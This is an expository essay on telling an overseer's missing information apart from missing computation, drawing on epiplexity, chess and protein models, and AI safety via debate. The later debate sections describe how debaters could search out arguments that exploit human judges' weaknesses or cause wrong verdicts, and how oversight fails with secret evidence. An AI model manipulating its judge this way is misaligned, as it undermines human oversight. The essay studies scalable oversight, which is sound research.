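Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, started from the observer instead. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y*) is the observer's uncertainty about *Y* with the best of these methods, and *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains when the method can also use *X*. Both are averages of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the method gave to the right answer. The **usable information** that *X* provides about *Y* is the difference:

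*I*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose an army will attack at either dawn or dusk, with equal probability, and a spy intercepts the encrypted order. With unlimited computation, the spy could try every key and learn the time, so the order carries 1 bit of mutual information about the attack. A spy who can't break the cipher has to guess, so the order carries no usable information to them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a message raises its usable information, whereas under the data processing inequality, processing a message can't raise its mutual information.

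For a single question, this definition does put information and computation on one scale. An observer's uncertainty splits into two parts:

*H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) + [*H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)]

Here *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited computation, so it is the information gap in bits. The bracketed term is the computation gap. For the coin in the sealed box, the information gap is 1 bit and the computation gap is zero. For someone who has a 300-digit number and can only guess which 150-digit prime divides it, the information gap is zero and the computation gap is about 490 bits.

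Usable information works less well for describing what a model has learned. Finzi and colleagues object that 𝒱 limits only the time an observer takes to make a prediction, not the time needed to find a good prediction method. 𝒱 could therefore include a network as good as AlphaZero's from the start, without counting the computation needed to train it. Usable information also depends only on how uncertain the observer remains, not on how much the observer had to learn to become less uncertain.

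### Splitting data into structure and apparent randomness

Epiplexity is meant to fill that gap. Imagine sending a dataset *X* to someone in two parts. You first send a program *P* that gives a probability to every dataset that might have occurred. Then you send the actual dataset in a code based on those probabilities, which takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*X*)) bits. A more detailed program takes longer to send but makes the data cheaper to encode. Among all the programs that run within a time limit *T*, let *P*\* be the one that minimises the average total:

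|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and E stands for the average over the datasets that the source might produce. Finzi and colleagues give each part of the minimum its own name:

- **epiplexity**: *S*<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*) = |*P*\*|
- **time-bounded entropy**: *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*) = E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*\*(*X*)]

Suppose a source produces a million independent bits, of which nine in ten are 1s on average. A program that treats every sequence as equally likely might be 50 bits long, and encoding the data with it would take another million bits. A program that includes the nine-in-ten figure might be 100 bits long, but encoding the data would then take only about 469,000 bits. If no program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 100 bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 469,000 bits.

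Pseudorandom generators show how computation can change these numbers without any new data. Take a generator that stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all the rest. But its time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits for any observer who lacks the seed and has only a realistic amount of time. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an output of *n* bits,

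*H*<sub>*T*</sub> ≥ *n* − 2 − *n*ε  and  *S*<sub>*T*</sub> ≤ *c* + *n*ε

where *c* is a constant and ε is the biggest advantage that any feasible test has in telling the output from coin flips. For a strong generator, ε is negligible. The proof works because a feasible program that compressed the output noticeably would itself be such a test. So the generator turns 256 bits of uncertainty into nearly a million, but creates almost nothing that the observer could learn.

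Proving that data can have a lot of epiplexity is harder. Finzi and colleagues show that, if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. This growth is very slow, and the proof doesn't provide an example. The evidence for larger amounts comes from training neural networks.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

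Nobody can search every possible program for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks. They can't just count the bits in a network's weights, because a network with billions of parameters must contain very little information if it has trained on only a few examples, as *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) points out. The better approach is to describe how to repeat the training.

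The quicker of two methods uses the loss curve, which tracks how badly the network predicts new data as it trains. Let *P<sub>i</sub>* be the network at step *i*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* the next piece of training data. Before training on *z<sub>i</sub>*, the network can encode it in log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P<sub>i</sub>*(*z<sub>i</sub>*)) bits. Someone who starts with an identical network can decode *z<sub>i</sub>*, take the same training step, and carry on until they have both the data and the final network, *P<sub>M</sub>*. To estimate the size of the network alone, Finzi and colleagues subtract the cost of encoding the same data with the final network:

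|*P*| ≈ Σ [log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P<sub>i</sub>*(*z<sub>i</sub>*) − log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P<sub>M</sub>*(*z<sub>i</sub>*)]

On a graph, this estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens and then stays there, the area is half of 2 × 1 billion, which is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The estimate is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

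Finzi and colleagues call this method heuristic for two reasons. First, both totals could be overestimates, so subtracting one from the other could give a result that is too high or too low. Second, even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might not run within the time limit. Liu and colleagues used an adapted version of this method to estimate how much a model could learn from its own puzzles, so their estimates have the same weaknesses.

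Qiu and colleagues developed a more rigorous method called requential coding. A teacher network trains on real data, while a student network generates possible training examples from a shared random seed. The teacher chooses which examples the student trains on, and the code records only these choices. Anyone with the seed and the choices can generate the same examples and rebuild the student without the teacher.

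Encoding each choice takes about KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) bits, where KL is a standard measure of how far the teacher's probabilities, *Q*, differ from the student's, *P*. If the two networks agree completely, any example will do, and encoding the choice takes almost no bits. The total therefore leaves out the random details of the training data, which the loss-curve method has to encode and then subtract.

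Measured this way, language models contain about 1 bit per parameter if their developers balanced model size and training data to get the best result from a given amount of compute. This is well below the limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found by having models memorise random strings. In the experiments by Finzi and colleagues, the loss-curve estimates were usually several times larger than the requential ones. The two methods mostly ranked similar datasets in the same order, so the quicker loss-curve method is useful for rough comparisons.

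### Three simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested epiplexity on **cellular automata**. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which all the cells change at once. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, each with a standard number. The researchers trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps.

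| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Rule 15 moves the row one place to the right at each step and flips every cell. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the result is the original row moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, because the rule produces a mixture of regular and unpredictable behaviour. The programs for the three rules are almost equally short and take about the same time to run, but the networks learned much only from rule 54.

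The results depend on the observer being a neural network that must output the answer directly. A program a few lines long could apply the rule without making any mistakes. For the 100 million cells in the test data, it would need about 5 billion cell updates, far less work than training even a small network. By the strict definition, all three datasets therefore have almost no epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that considering only one type of network can cause errors, which they expect to be minor in most cases, but here the restriction accounts for the whole effect.

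Another experiment shows what happens when a network has enough computation to apply the rule. It used rule 54 again, this time for 64 steps. Some networks predicted the last row directly, while others first wrote out the row after every four steps.

With little computation, direct prediction worked better, and the estimated epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimate dropped. This is probably because the direct networks had to learn a growing collection of shortcuts, such as which shapes travel along the row and what happens when they collide, while the step-by-step networks needed little more than the rule. The explanation is inferred from the description lengths, not from examining how the networks work.

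AlphaZero's network seems to be a collection of shortcuts of this kind. Its megabytes replace some of the computation that backward induction would take. With enough computing power, a short program could do the induction itself, and the structure in the network would be unnecessary.

### The same chess games in two orders

Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Shannon entropy does not:

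*H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*X* | *Y*)

For an observer with limited computation, though, the order of the data can matter a great deal. If a file lists two large primes and then their product, a reader can predict the product by multiplying. If the product comes first, the reader has to factor it to predict the primes, which takes far more computation.

Finzi and colleagues tested a milder version of this with human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained some networks on each game's moves followed by its final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. Working out a position from the moves is routine, but working out how a game might have reached a position requires a better understanding of the board. With enough computation, the position-first data had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity than the moves-first data. With very little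 computation, the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only superficial patterns that were the same in both orders.

The researchers then gave a 10-million-parameter network from each set 50,000 examples of a new task. The two did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the network that had trained with the position first was much better at sorting positions into nine groups according to Stockfish's evaluation of who was ahead. This suggests that the extra structure was useful knowledge about chess. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any given task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

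### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues compared different kinds of data by training networks of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Each token was a single character or pixel. Each dataset probably contained 5 billion tokens, the figure given in the main text and appendix, although the caption of their chart gives 1 billion.

Qiu and colleagues found that text had the most epiplexity, or learnable structure, followed by chess and then images, which had far less than text. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even for text, structure made up only a tiny part of the total.

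For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published formulas for how a network's loss falls as it gets larger and trains on more data. If the part of the loss that depends on data falls as (*D*<sub>0</sub>/*D*)<sup>β</sup> for *D* training tokens, then the epiplexity of a dataset of *N* tokens approaches

*S* = β/(1 − β) · *D*<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup> · *N*<sup>1−β</sup>

as the computing budget grows. With their constants, this comes to roughly 11 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of text and 0.6 gigabytes for a trillion pixels from 32 × 32 images. These figures depend on the heuristic method and on extrapolating the formulas a long way, so the ratio between them is more informative than either number.

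The formula also assumes that the observer is an ordinary neural network, however large. Finzi and colleagues suggest that with vastly more computation, a much shorter program might explain natural data by simulating the laws of physics. The program would still need information about which possibility occurred wherever the laws allow more than one.

### What epiplexity leaves out

Epiplexity doesn't separate knowledge gained from outside data and knowledge gained by computation. Suppose Marie Curie's birthday appears in thousands of documents in a dataset. It takes fewer bits to put the date in the program once than to encode it every time it appears, so the date counts towards epiplexity. A method for adding numbers counts in the same way if it makes thousands of sums easier to predict, although only the date had to come from outside data. Time-bounded entropy has the same problem, because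 it can be just as high for the output of rule 30 as for real coin flips.

One possible solution is to measure the epiplexity that remains when the observer already has the rules. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates a market crisis. A model can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but their epiplexity may fall sharply if the model also has the simulator's code. This works only if the model has enough compute to run the code. Someone who knows the rules of chess still has almost everything to learn about playing well, so we also have to ask what would remain with unlimited computation.

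*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) measures what a system has learned about its environment by the mutual information *I*(*W*; *Z*), where *Z* stands for the facts about the environment that could have been different and *W* now stands for the system's weights and memory. This is the number of bits the system contains about those facts. By the data processing inequality, a system that starts with no information about *Z* can't end up with more bits about it than its training data contained. This limit is useful here because it means that computation alone can't raise the score.

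Takahashi and Hayashi stress that the result depends on the choice of *Z*, which researchers should fix before comparing systems. Here, *Z* should include only facts that unlimited computation on what we take as given could not settle. We then need to measure the outside information in each system's network, *I*(*W*; *Z*), and the total structure the system has learned.

| System | Taken as given | Outside information in the network | Total learned structure |
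|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | The rules and the training program | Almost none | At most the megabytes in its weights |
| AlphaFold | The laws of physics | Some, such as which kinds of protein sequence occur in nature | Not measured |
| Language model | The laws of physics and logic | Probably a lot, including names, dates and the meanings of words | About 1 bit per parameter when size and data are well balanced |

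The entries depend on what we take as given. If we don't take the rules of chess as given, AlphaZero's outside information rises by up to a few hundred bytes. If we take the laws of physics and a protein's sequence as given, and the protein follows Anfinsen's rule, its measured shape adds no outside information, however much the measurement helped AlphaFold.

Allen-Zhu and Li came close to measuring *I*(*W*; *Z*) for small language models when they tested how many facts the models could store. They could do this because the facts were random details about imaginary people, so none followed from anything else. With real text or real proteins, a researcher would first have to work out which facts follow from which others. For a folded protein, that can be as hard as predicting its shape from physics.

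## Does a model's training source decide what its overseer is missing?

Whether unlimited computation would settle a question for an overseer depends on the question and on what the overseer already has, not on how the system got its answer. AlphaZero's network contains almost no outside information, while a language model's probably contains a lot, but this doesn't mean that AlphaZero's overseer lacks only computation or that a language model's overseer lacks information. The training source matters in other ways, such as which mistakes to expect and whether anyone else can rebuild the system.

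### One chess claim from three systems

Suppose an overseer has a chess position and wants to know whether White can force a win. Three programs answer "yes". One is AlphaZero, which learned from the rules. Another learned from a different program's judgements, and the third is a language model that learned chess from records of human games.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a network of the middle kind. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and ran Stockfish for a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position, which would take a single processor about 24 years. Stockfish estimated each move's chance of winning for the player making it, and a transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning,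 without looking ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues gave several programs 10,000 chess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

| System | Where its chess came from | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, with search | The rules, through self-play | 95.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Stockfish's estimates for positions from human games | 95.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model | Human text | 66.5% |

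The overseer can check the claim in the same ways whichever program made it. They can run Stockfish on the position for an hour, play it out against a strong opponent, or look it up in the tables of solved endings if it has seven pieces or fewer. To be certain, they need a winning answer to every defence. The rules determine whether such answers exist, so the overseer has a computation gap, even if the program learned all its chess from people.

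The puzzle scores give the overseer a reason to trust AlphaZero's answer more than the language model's before checking either. But a track record is information about the program rather than the position. An overseer with unlimited computation would not need it, though it may be the best evidence available to a real overseer.

In rare cases, however, a diagram of the board doesn't settle whether White can still win, because a chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for moves that would repeat a position a third time, because their network receives the current position but not the earlier moves. An overseer with only the diagram has the same information gap, which the record of the game would close.

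### Three claims from one language model

Now suppose that a single language model gives an overseer three answers, about an equation, a protein and a private conversation.

| Claim | What the overseer lacks | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| This equation has no whole-number solutions | Computation, if there is a proof | A proof that a program such as Lean can check |
| Residues 12 and 80 of this protein touch | Computation, if the sequence fixes the shape under the stated conditions | A laboratory measurement or, in principle, a simulation |
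| Anna told her sister on Tuesday that she would resign | Information | Anna, her sister, or a message between them |

The training source can't explain these differences, because all three answers came from the same network, trained on the same text. The model may even have recalled all three, from a textbook, a protein database and a leaked email. The overseer could still check the theorem by working through a proof, but no amount of work would confirm what Anna said.

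We therefore can't reliably infer what an overseer needs to check an answer from what the model needed to produce it. For example, a model that has lost Marie Curie's birthday has an information gap, but an overseer with an encyclopaedia can look up the date.

Many useful answers combine both kinds of claim. If a language model recommends 300 mg of a drug for a child, it may have multiplied a dose of 15 mg per kilogram by a weight of 20 kilograms. Anyone can redo the multiplication, but checking the weight requires weighing the child.

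### What the training source does change

A system's training source limits which of its answers can depend on outside facts. AlphaZero learned only from the rules and its own games, so an overseer who has the rules can be sure that none of its correct answers about perfect play depend on a fact the overseer lacks. The overseer of a language model can't be sure of this, and has to judge for each claim whether it depends on such a fact.

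The training source also determines who can rebuild the system. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that a network of contributors continuously trains the public project Leela Chess Zero. An overseer can therefore check AlphaZero's answers against Leela's without any data from DeepMind. Others can also rebuild Ruoss and colleagues' system, because the team published its data, code and finished networks, but nobody could have recovered those 10 million human games from the rules. If a developer keeps a language model's training text secret, outsiders can't rebuild the model even with unlimited computing power. A rebuilt system isn't a fully independent check, though, because two programs that learned in the same way may share the same weaknesses.

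### Mistakes from search and mistakes from data

A program that relies on search makes mistakes when it doesn't search far enough or searches in the wrong places. In a chess **fortress**, for example, the weaker side sets up a barrier that the stronger side can never break. A program that searches a limited number of moves ahead finds that the stronger side keeps its extra pieces, and may rate the position as a win for that side. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network from the Leela project that, in one example, finds the only move that draws and correctly rates the position as a draw. According to the paper, the leading engines that rely on traditional search miss ideas like this. Correcting such a mistake takes no new data, because the rules already determine that the position is a draw.

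A program that learns from labels can also learn their faults. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an ordinary score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such case as a 100% chance of winning. Their labels therefore did not distinguish a quick mate from a slow one. In one game against a person, a small version of their network had a mate in three but chose a mate in five. A program like this can switch from one winning plan to another until it draws or even loses. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%.

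This may partly explain why the largest network had a Lichess rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. People often resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on and give the network more chances to make mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that the two ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may take more advantage of the network's occasional blunders.

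More training on the same labels wouldn't teach the network to prefer the faster mate, because the labels don't distinguish it from the slower one. An overseer can still find the faster mate by calculation, so the overseer is missing computation, even though the program's mistake came from its data.

A model trained on human games doesn't necessarily learn all the mistakes in them. *Transcendence* (2024) describes small transformers trained only on the moves and results of Lichess games between players at or below a chosen rating. The paper argues that such a model can outplay the people it learned from if it strongly favours its most probable moves. If ten players tend to make different mistakes, the most common move among them may still be good, but favouring that move doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake.

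So an overseer should look for different mistakes in different systems. With a search program, they might test long, quiet positions in which nothing seems to happen. With a network that learned from labels, they should find out how people produced the labels and which distinctions the labels leave out.

### Private data

Suppose a company trains a model on hospital records that it won't share. One of the model's answers is that, in those records, patients on drug A went home two days earlier on average than patients on drug B. An overseer with the records could check this by calculating two averages, so they have at most a small computation gap. An overseer without the records has an information gap, because no calculation on what they have will reveal the averages. The model and its claim are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the overseer's access to the records.

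Keeping data private creates an information gap only when the answer doesn't follow from what the overseer already has. If the company had a private table of solved chess endings, an outsider would lack only computation, because the rules determine every entry. The same is true of a secret measurement of a protein's shape if the protein's sequence and the conditions determine that shape.

The company might hope to prove its claim without revealing the records. Cryptographers have invented **zero-knowledge proofs**, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether debate can offer similar privacy. In its mathematical model, only one debater has a secret piece of evidence, called a witness. The debaters and the judge can consult an **oracle**, an outside source, such as a laboratory or a human expert,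 that answers questions computation alone can't settle.

The paper shows that debate can't keep the witness hidden in this setting. An honest opponent has no secrets and only a realistic amount of computing power, so the judge could also play the opponent's part. The debate then reduces to one AI system trying to convince one judge, and the paper's impossibility result for that case applies. The result covers secret evidence for a particular claim, not training data in general. It would apply to the hospital records if they were themselves the evidence in a debate of this form.

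### When measuring is cheaper than calculating

So far we have classified gaps by imagining unlimited computation, but real overseers have deadlines and budgets. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a type of steel beam will hold ten tonnes. She could run a simulation for £50,000, or load a spare beam with weights for £500. The answer follows from the design and the laws of physics, so by definition she has a computation gap, but in practice she will treat the answer as missing information and measure it.

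We can state this more generally. If *C* is the cost of calculating an answer, *M* is the cost of measuring it, and *B* is the overseer's budget, then whenever

*M* ≤ *B* < *C*

the overseer has to measure, whatever the definition says. Large proteins are often in this position, since a laboratory can measure shapes that nobody can afford to simulate. The line also moves as computers improve. If *C* falls below *M*, the overseer will start calculating instead, although nothing about the question has changed. On this view, the line between missing information and missing computation is relative to a budget.

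Irving, Christiano and Amodei used a similar idea in their influential paper *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted to study systems that reason better than their judges, but few existed, so they proposed giving the debaters information that the judge couldn't see. This extra information stood in for better reasoning. In their experiment, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and argued for different answers by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a small neural network. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

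The substitution makes sense if the two gaps look alike to a judge with limited computation, but an overseer can still use the distinction to tell which remedies can work. The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but the rules of the experiment prevented them from revealing false ones. Irving and colleagues point out that debate needs this kind of guarantee, and that two agents can't usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the result. A judge who lacks a fact needs a reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the evidence, while a judge who lacks only computation can sometimes check a debater's reasoning step by step without trusting anyone.

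The engineer also benefits from knowing that what she lacks is computation, because she can use the £500 test to check a cheaper, rougher formula and then apply that formula to thousands of other beams. By contrast, someone who opens a box to look at one coin learns nothing about how the next coin landed.

Later experiments suggest that judges also respond differently to the two gaps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that many tests of debate hid a decisive passage from the judge, and that debate can help by revealing what it says. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge already has the whole problem, researchers found that debate had smaller gains over **consultancy**, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. These tasks differ in other ways, such as how well the judge does without help, so the hidden text may not explain the whole difference.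 Still, the results are a reason not to assume that success with hidden text will carry over to hard reasoning.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about little-known developments in science and technology in front of non-expert human judges, without hiding any text. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

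Carro and colleagues describe the debaters' advantage as general capability, but the judges seem to have lacked facts that the debaters supplied from their training. One question, for example, was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, which nobody could answer by reasoning alone. The judges could notice when a story was inconsistent, but a debate contains no independent evidence that the facts in it are true.

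### Is AI's advantage mostly in learned facts?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that AI systems' advantage over people is more likely to lie in facts about the universe that the AI has learned and people haven't than in better computation. They think researchers working on the theory of debate have focused on the wrong advantage, since they usually assume it is computational.

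The argument starts from the **extended Church–Turing thesis**, the conjecture that a standard computer, or at least a quantum one, can simulate any physically possible machine without a drastic loss of speed. For example, simulating a process with *n* steps might take *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, but not 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Most researchers also believe, though no one has proved it, that even quantum computers have no fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem. If both beliefs are right, no AI system can have such a method, however intelligent it is.

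Computer scientists classify simple models of protein folding as NP-hard, yet AlphaFold seems to solve the problem. Lechner and colleagues conclude that it has probably learned something about which proteins occur in nature, and so doesn't have to solve the worst cases.

This account of AlphaFold is plausible, but it doesn't show that the overseer lacks information. A protein's shape may still follow from its sequence and the conditions, whatever AlphaFold learned about proteins in general. AlphaFold also learned from measurements and sequences that people had collected and published, so it had no exclusive access to the facts. Its advantage came from finding patterns in that data that nobody had extracted.

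AlphaZero is a harder case for the argument. It plays chess far better than any person, but it learned no facts about the universe beyond the rules, which people already knew, so its advantage must be computational.

This doesn't contradict the Church–Turing thesis, because AlphaZero plays very well without playing perfectly. The thesis rules out certain shortcuts, but it allows one machine to do much more ordinary computation than another. Suppose a method takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps and *n* is 10,000, which makes a trillion steps. A computer that does a trillion steps a second finishes in one second, while a person who does one step a second needs about 32,000 years, so the person has no practical way to check the answer by repeating the work.

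Through self-play, AlphaZero learned which positions tend to arise and who usually wins them, all of which it could compute from the rules. Lechner and colleagues could reply that this is still learning, much as AlphaFold learned about natural proteins. But "learning" covers both taking in facts from outside and storing the results of calculations, and only the outside facts can leave an overseer with an information gap. The argument gives good reason to think that powerful AI systems must learn, but it doesn't show where they get what they learn.

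Their claim may hold for some uses of language models, which contain more scattered facts than any one person knows. Even then, an overseer can often look the facts up in a library or with a search engine. For a new mathematical proof, the overseer is more likely to lack the time and skill needed to find the proof.

### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Lechner and colleagues also study how debaters learn from a judge. In each round of their model, one debater, the Proposer, answers a yes-or-no question and then argues about the answer with another, the Responder. The judge gives a verdict, but nobody tells the debaters the right answer. They don't know in advance which arguments will convince this judge, only a range of possibilities. The aim is for the Proposer to give as few wrong answers as possible over many rounds.

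In this model, the debaters are the ones who lack information. They need to learn how the judge decides, and they can learn this only from the judge's verdicts. The theorems therefore concern what AI systems must learn from people, and they don't test the claim that AI systems know more facts than people do.

Lechner and colleagues define a number *d*, the **debate learning dimension**, which depends on the range of possible judges. If the debaters cooperate and don't choose at random, and the judge never errs, the debaters' best strategy makes at most *d* mistakes, and no strategy can guarantee fewer.

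Debaters that only try to win may learn less. If the Proposer is always right and argues well, the Responder loses every round whatever it does. A Responder that only minimizes its worst possible total losses therefore has no reason to prefer one strategy to another. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses a debater could have avoided, which they call **regret**.

Even then, opposed debaters can fail. In one example, the judge's verdict on one easy question always reveals the answer, so cooperating debaters get it wrong at most once. On the other questions, a Proposer can only guess which argument will work, so it may lose half of its debates. A Proposer that ignores the verdict and keeps guessing on the easy question does no worse than this, so it still counts as optimal. If the easy question keeps coming up, half of its answers will be wrong. A Proposer that remembered the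 verdict would also count as optimal, so the example shows that the standard is too weak to guarantee learning, not that competition prevents it.

Wrong verdicts can do a lot of damage. A simple version of another of their examples, in which the same question comes up repeatedly, shows why. If the right answer is "no", the judge always says no. If it is "yes", the judge says yes only on hearing one particular argument out of 40, and the debaters don't know which.

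Together, the debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they make at most 10 mistakes. Suppose that up to five of the judge's yes verdicts could wrongly be no. The debaters then have to try every argument six times to be sure, which takes 120 rounds, and the same strategy can make 60 mistakes. Five wrong verdicts out of 120, or about 4%, multiply the possible mistakes by six.

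Lechner and colleagues prove that, with *k* wrong verdicts, in some cases every strategy makes a number of mistakes roughly proportional to *kd*. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. When a system instead learns directly from labelled examples, each wrong label eventually adds only about one mistake. These results are for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which verdicts are wrong. A human judge's errors may do less harm, unless the debaters learn to cause them.

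### Is Go a special case?

Debate theory generally treats the judge's problem as a lack of computation. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm and the debaters as having unlimited computing power, and prove that debate lets such a judge settle much harder questions than it could alone. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) likewise describes debate as a way to oversee computations that the judge couldn't feasibly carry out.

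The theory does leave some room for missing facts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the debaters' time as well as the judge's, and lets the judge ask an oracle a small number of questions. If two debaters disagree about an analysis of 10,000 laboratory samples, for example, they might narrow the dispute down to one sample, which the judge can then have tested again. The judge gets the missing computation from the debate and the missing fact from the oracle, which in this case is the repeat test. So the objection that AI systems know more facts than people is most serious when no oracle can supply those facts, as with a private conversation that nobody recorded.

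Irving and colleagues use Go to explain why debate might work. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero has chosen a good move, but can watch two copies play the game out and count the score. Some sceptics object that Go is a special case because everyone knows its rules. AlphaZero is superhuman only in its search through possible games, and competition between the players is a good check on that search.

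In an argument about what is right or fair, there may be no agreed way to score the result. If people tend to fall for certain bad arguments, a system that searches for winning arguments will find those arguments. Unlike a move in Go, which doesn't change how the game is scored, a well-chosen story can change how a listener judges everything that follows. People could learn to resist such tricks, but someone would first have to decide what good judgement is, and that may be most of the problem.

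One reply is to use debate for mathematics and physics instead. This largely answers the objection for mathematics, because the rules of proof are as definite as those of Go, but physics also needs experiments. People argued about nature for thousands of years and made little progress until they began to test their predictions.

For moral questions, it isn't clear whether the overseer lacks information or computation. Some philosophers think enough reflection would lead everyone to the same answers, in which case the overseer lacks computation. Others think the answers depend on what particular people care about, which the overseer would have to ask them. The training source doesn't resolve this, because the same language model can argue about a Go position or about whether a tax is just, and the rules of the game settle only the first.

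## How can an overseer check a system trained from rules alone?

In Irving and colleagues' Go example, a weak player tests AlphaZero's move by watching two copies of the program play the game out. The player only has to check that the moves are legal and the final score is right, and can do both from the rules without trusting either copy.

### How a refutation works

The stone game described earlier, in which players take one or two stones at a time and whoever takes the last stone wins, is small enough to show a refutation in full. Suppose there are eight stones, and an overseer who doesn't know how to play well asks a program for the best move. The program's answer is to take one.

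A second program disagrees, so they play it out. The first program takes one stone, leaving seven. The second takes one, leaving six. The first takes two, leaving four, and the second takes one, leaving three. Whether the first program then takes one or two, the second takes the rest and wins. The second program can always win from seven stones by leaving a multiple of three, but the overseer can see who took the last stone without knowing this.

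In Irving and colleagues' general version, two AI systems make statements instead of moves. Both see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

Suppose two systems debate where to go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first points out that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or the weather, because a good debater follows the single line of argument most likely to win. Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that experiments would have to test this claim in each setting.

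### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time (a fixed power of the question's length) decide any question in **PSPACE**, if both debaters play perfectly and the number of statements is limited in the same way. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

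To see how this works, let *H* be the judge, *q* the question and *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on the statements. The debater who argues for "yes" can force a win if

there is an *x*<sub>1</sub> such that, for every *x*<sub>2</sub>, there is an *x*<sub>3</sub> … such that *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, …) = yes

A forced win in chess has the same form. White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until checkmate.

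Go is in PSPACE if the number of turns has a polynomial limit. A computer can find the winner by working through one line of play at a time, storing only the current line and the best result so far at each turn, then reusing the same memory for the next line. On a large board the calculation could take billions of years, but it wouldn't need much memory.

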